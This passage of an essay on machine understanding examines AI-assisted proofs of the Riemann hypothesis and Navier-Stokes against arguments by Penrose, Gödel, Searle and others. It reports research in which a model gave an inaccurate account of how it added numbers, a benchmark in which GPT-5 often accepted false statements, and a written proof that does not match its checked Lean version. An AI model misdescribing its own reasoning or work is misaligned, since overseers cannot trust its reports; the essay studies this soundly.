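The proof didn't come from a random search. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Even with only two choices for each line, the number of possible proofs would have more than 22,000 digits. Claude couldn't have looked up a stored answer either, like the machine Block imagined, because nobody had a proof to store. Claude must have had some way of telling promising ideas from unpromising ones, and a functionalist will want to know what it was.

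### What the results mean for Lucas, Penrose and Gödel

Machines can do research-level mathematics, but this does not refute Lucas and Penrose, who claimed that for every program there is some truth that people can see and the program cannot prove. Even a program that settled all the Millennium problems could leave such a truth unproved. Everything that Lean accepts from its standard axioms is provable in a single formal system, so if that system is consistent, Gödel's theorem supplies an arithmetical truth that the system cannot prove.

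Nearly everything in the mathematical journals could also be written in Lean, though, so published human results don't reach beyond the system either. If people have an ability that no program could have, they have not needed it for the mathematics they publish. This weakens Penrose's case without refuting it. General training methods have now produced a program capable of advanced mathematics, which also counts a little against his claim that natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm because our ancestors had no use for one. Penrose could answer that the program learned from books by people who already understood the subject. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern number theory. This gives Penrose's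 answer some support, but human number theorists learned from the same books.

The proof also settles Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could vouch for, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. We now know that this system is consistent, and no one needed an oracle to find out, because people and a machine proved the hypothesis from other axioms that they already trusted. Trust of this kind has to start from an assumption. Two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof, but that result assumes set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

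Gödel's own claim about the mind is harder to test. He thought that mathematicians find new axioms by coming to understand their concepts better, and that no program could follow this method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs no new axioms, so it is not a counterexample. Claude's suggestion about the chain does look like progress in understanding a concept, since Claude found a substitute for repeated zeros where none seemed to exist. But Alpöge had led Claude to that point, and people had chosen the question in both of the famous cases.

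Searle's argument is unaffected, because he already grants that the program gives perfect answers. The systems reply, however, seems stronger here than it did for sums, which have the same answer whoever does them. A research proof contains choices that others might not have made, such as the length of the chain. Someone who carried out Claude's calculations by hand without knowing any number theory would not have made those choices, and the program's developers had not made them in advance. It is natural to say that the system made them, although Searle could still deny that it understood what it was choosing.

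### What happens inside a model when it adds

The most detailed evidence about how language models reach their answers concerns simple arithmetic in older models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, identified components that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which components activated which others.

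The model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

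Critics can reasonably say that the model was repeating what people write about addition. It lacked the access to its own reasoning that McCarthy planned for his robot. But explaining how one reached an answer is different from explaining why the answer is right. The carrying method correctly justifies 95, whatever happened inside the model. Similarly, an adult who just knows that seven and five make twelve may justify it to a child by counting on from seven. The abilities that functionalists associate with understanding a theorem mostly involve explaining why a result is right, for example by saying why each hypothesis is needed. So the mismatch is stronger evidence that the model lacked self-knowledge than that it didn't understand addition.

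The internal method is mildly encouraging for functionalists. The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the text contained no explicit sum, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. A table of memorised sums would not explain this ability to apply addition in new cases.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe a related method in three other models. These models represent a number by both a position along a line and positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks. On a clock with ten hours, nine hours after 6 is 5, which is the last digit of 36 + 59. Nobody designed this arrangement, so the researchers had to discover how to read the models' states as numbers, as Haugeland's reader did with the machine that printed digits in code, and a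 wrong reading would not have fitted the calculations.

This does not answer Kripke's sceptic. An estimate combined with a last digit gives the right answer only if the estimate is good enough, and for very long numbers it won't be. One could say the model computes some function that agrees with addition only for short numbers. But most people would say that the person who forgets to carry, and agrees she was wrong after counting the chairs, meant addition all along. The model resembles her if it can correct itself by writing the sum out in columns.

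### False theorems and flawed proofs

A student who understands a theorem should notice when someone changes it into a false one. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested this in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement, and had experts check the changes. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. A student who did that would have learned what proofs look like without always knowing when one was possible. GPT-5 is several generations old, so its score doesn't tell us how often the models of late 2026 would make the same mistake.

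A more recent case is less controlled but much harder. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of various AI models. Finding a gap in a long, previously unpublished argument is close to the ability functionalists have in mind. We don't know how many false alarms these people had to discard.

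The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses language models to find references, counterexamples and proofs, and that they still need considerable supervision. When one model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat agreement among the models as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

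Models can sometimes criticise their own work too. In Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but did prove that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann said they would. The previous record was 41.6%. Claude doubted the result and advised that people check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* adds that about 650 earlier ideas had failed. A system that only produced text in the style of a proof would have been unlikely to give up on those ideas, though doubting a correct proof is not a sign of complete understanding.

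### Explaining a new proof

The case for machine understanding is weakest on explanation, at least for the most famous results. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof for Navier–Stokes. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two don't correspond. The theorem is not in doubt, since the computer checked the Lean proof. But the written proof does not explain the Lean proof, and it could contain errors that the check would not catch. This is more serious than the mismatch over 36 + 59, where the explanation was at least a correct way to do the sum.

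For the Riemann hypothesis, there was at first no explanation to compare. Alpöge wrote that he had withheld the written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the real length was about 60,000. Alpöge also said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

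Within two days, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, and the inequality from thirteen further claims that it leaves unproved. That is a real start, because knowing which thirteen claims would be enough is a large part of knowing how a proof works. Sernau's version is another sign of progress, since it proves the same theorems in less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The pupil who saw that the proof about primes never needed 30,031 to be prime had also found something a proof could do without. But deleting lemmas that nothing else uses takes no insight, and Alpöge had guessed that most of his 17 million lines were unnecessary. It would be worth finding out how much of the shortening came from better ideas rather than tidying.

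### Whose understanding is missing

Much of the current debate among mathematicians is about whether *people* understand the new proofs. Tao ranked three of November's results by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann hypothesis last. In an early September post, Tao (2026) had warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He thought the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, and that the problem was valuable for what mathematicians might learn by solving it.

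In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) turn this worry into an argument about what a proof is. A *logical* proof is one a machine could check without understanding it. An *intelligible* proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution must be both, and conclude that OpenAI had provided an answer but not yet a solution. They take the same view of Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

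De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than correct answers. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, similarly says that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. But whether a proof gives us understanding is a different question from whether the system that found it understands it. A good textbook, for example, gives people understanding without having any. Conversely, if a machine or a Martian fully understood a proof too long for any human mind, De Toffoli and Duede would still say that we lacked a solution. They would be right, but that would not mean the machine or Martian lacked understanding.

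Our failure to follow a proof is therefore only indirect evidence about the machine. Someone who understands an argument can usually explain at least its main idea to another expert. It would count against Claude if it still could not do this for its own proof after some years, but a few weeks is not long enough to tell. Alpöge has already explained in one paragraph an idea of Claude's that other number theorists could recognise as surprising.

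Opinion about the machines themselves is divided. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) gives the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's reasons for believing that AI does not think or reason as humans do. The study of 36 + 59 supports her, since few people add by combining an estimate with a last digit. But a functionalist can accept that a machine understands by unusual means, just as one program can sort a list by merging and another by swapping. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called his post about the new proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". He was mocking the term "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, co-author of the octopus test, and others had used for language models because they thought the models only stitch together likely sequences of words. That description has become hard to believe as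 an account of what the models can do, though Bender could still say, as Searle would, that the words mean nothing to them.

The more useful question for a functionalist is how much of a given proof a given model understands. There is now fair evidence of the connected abilities that functionalists describe for addition and for finding errors in other people's arguments. For the Riemann hypothesis, there is a correct proof, one striking idea and an unfinished guide. Turing's oral examination would add more evidence of understanding than a proof of another famous theorem. A number theorist could ask Claude why the chain needs √X links, what would go wrong with half as many, and which closely related statements the same method fails to prove, and then check the answers in Lean.
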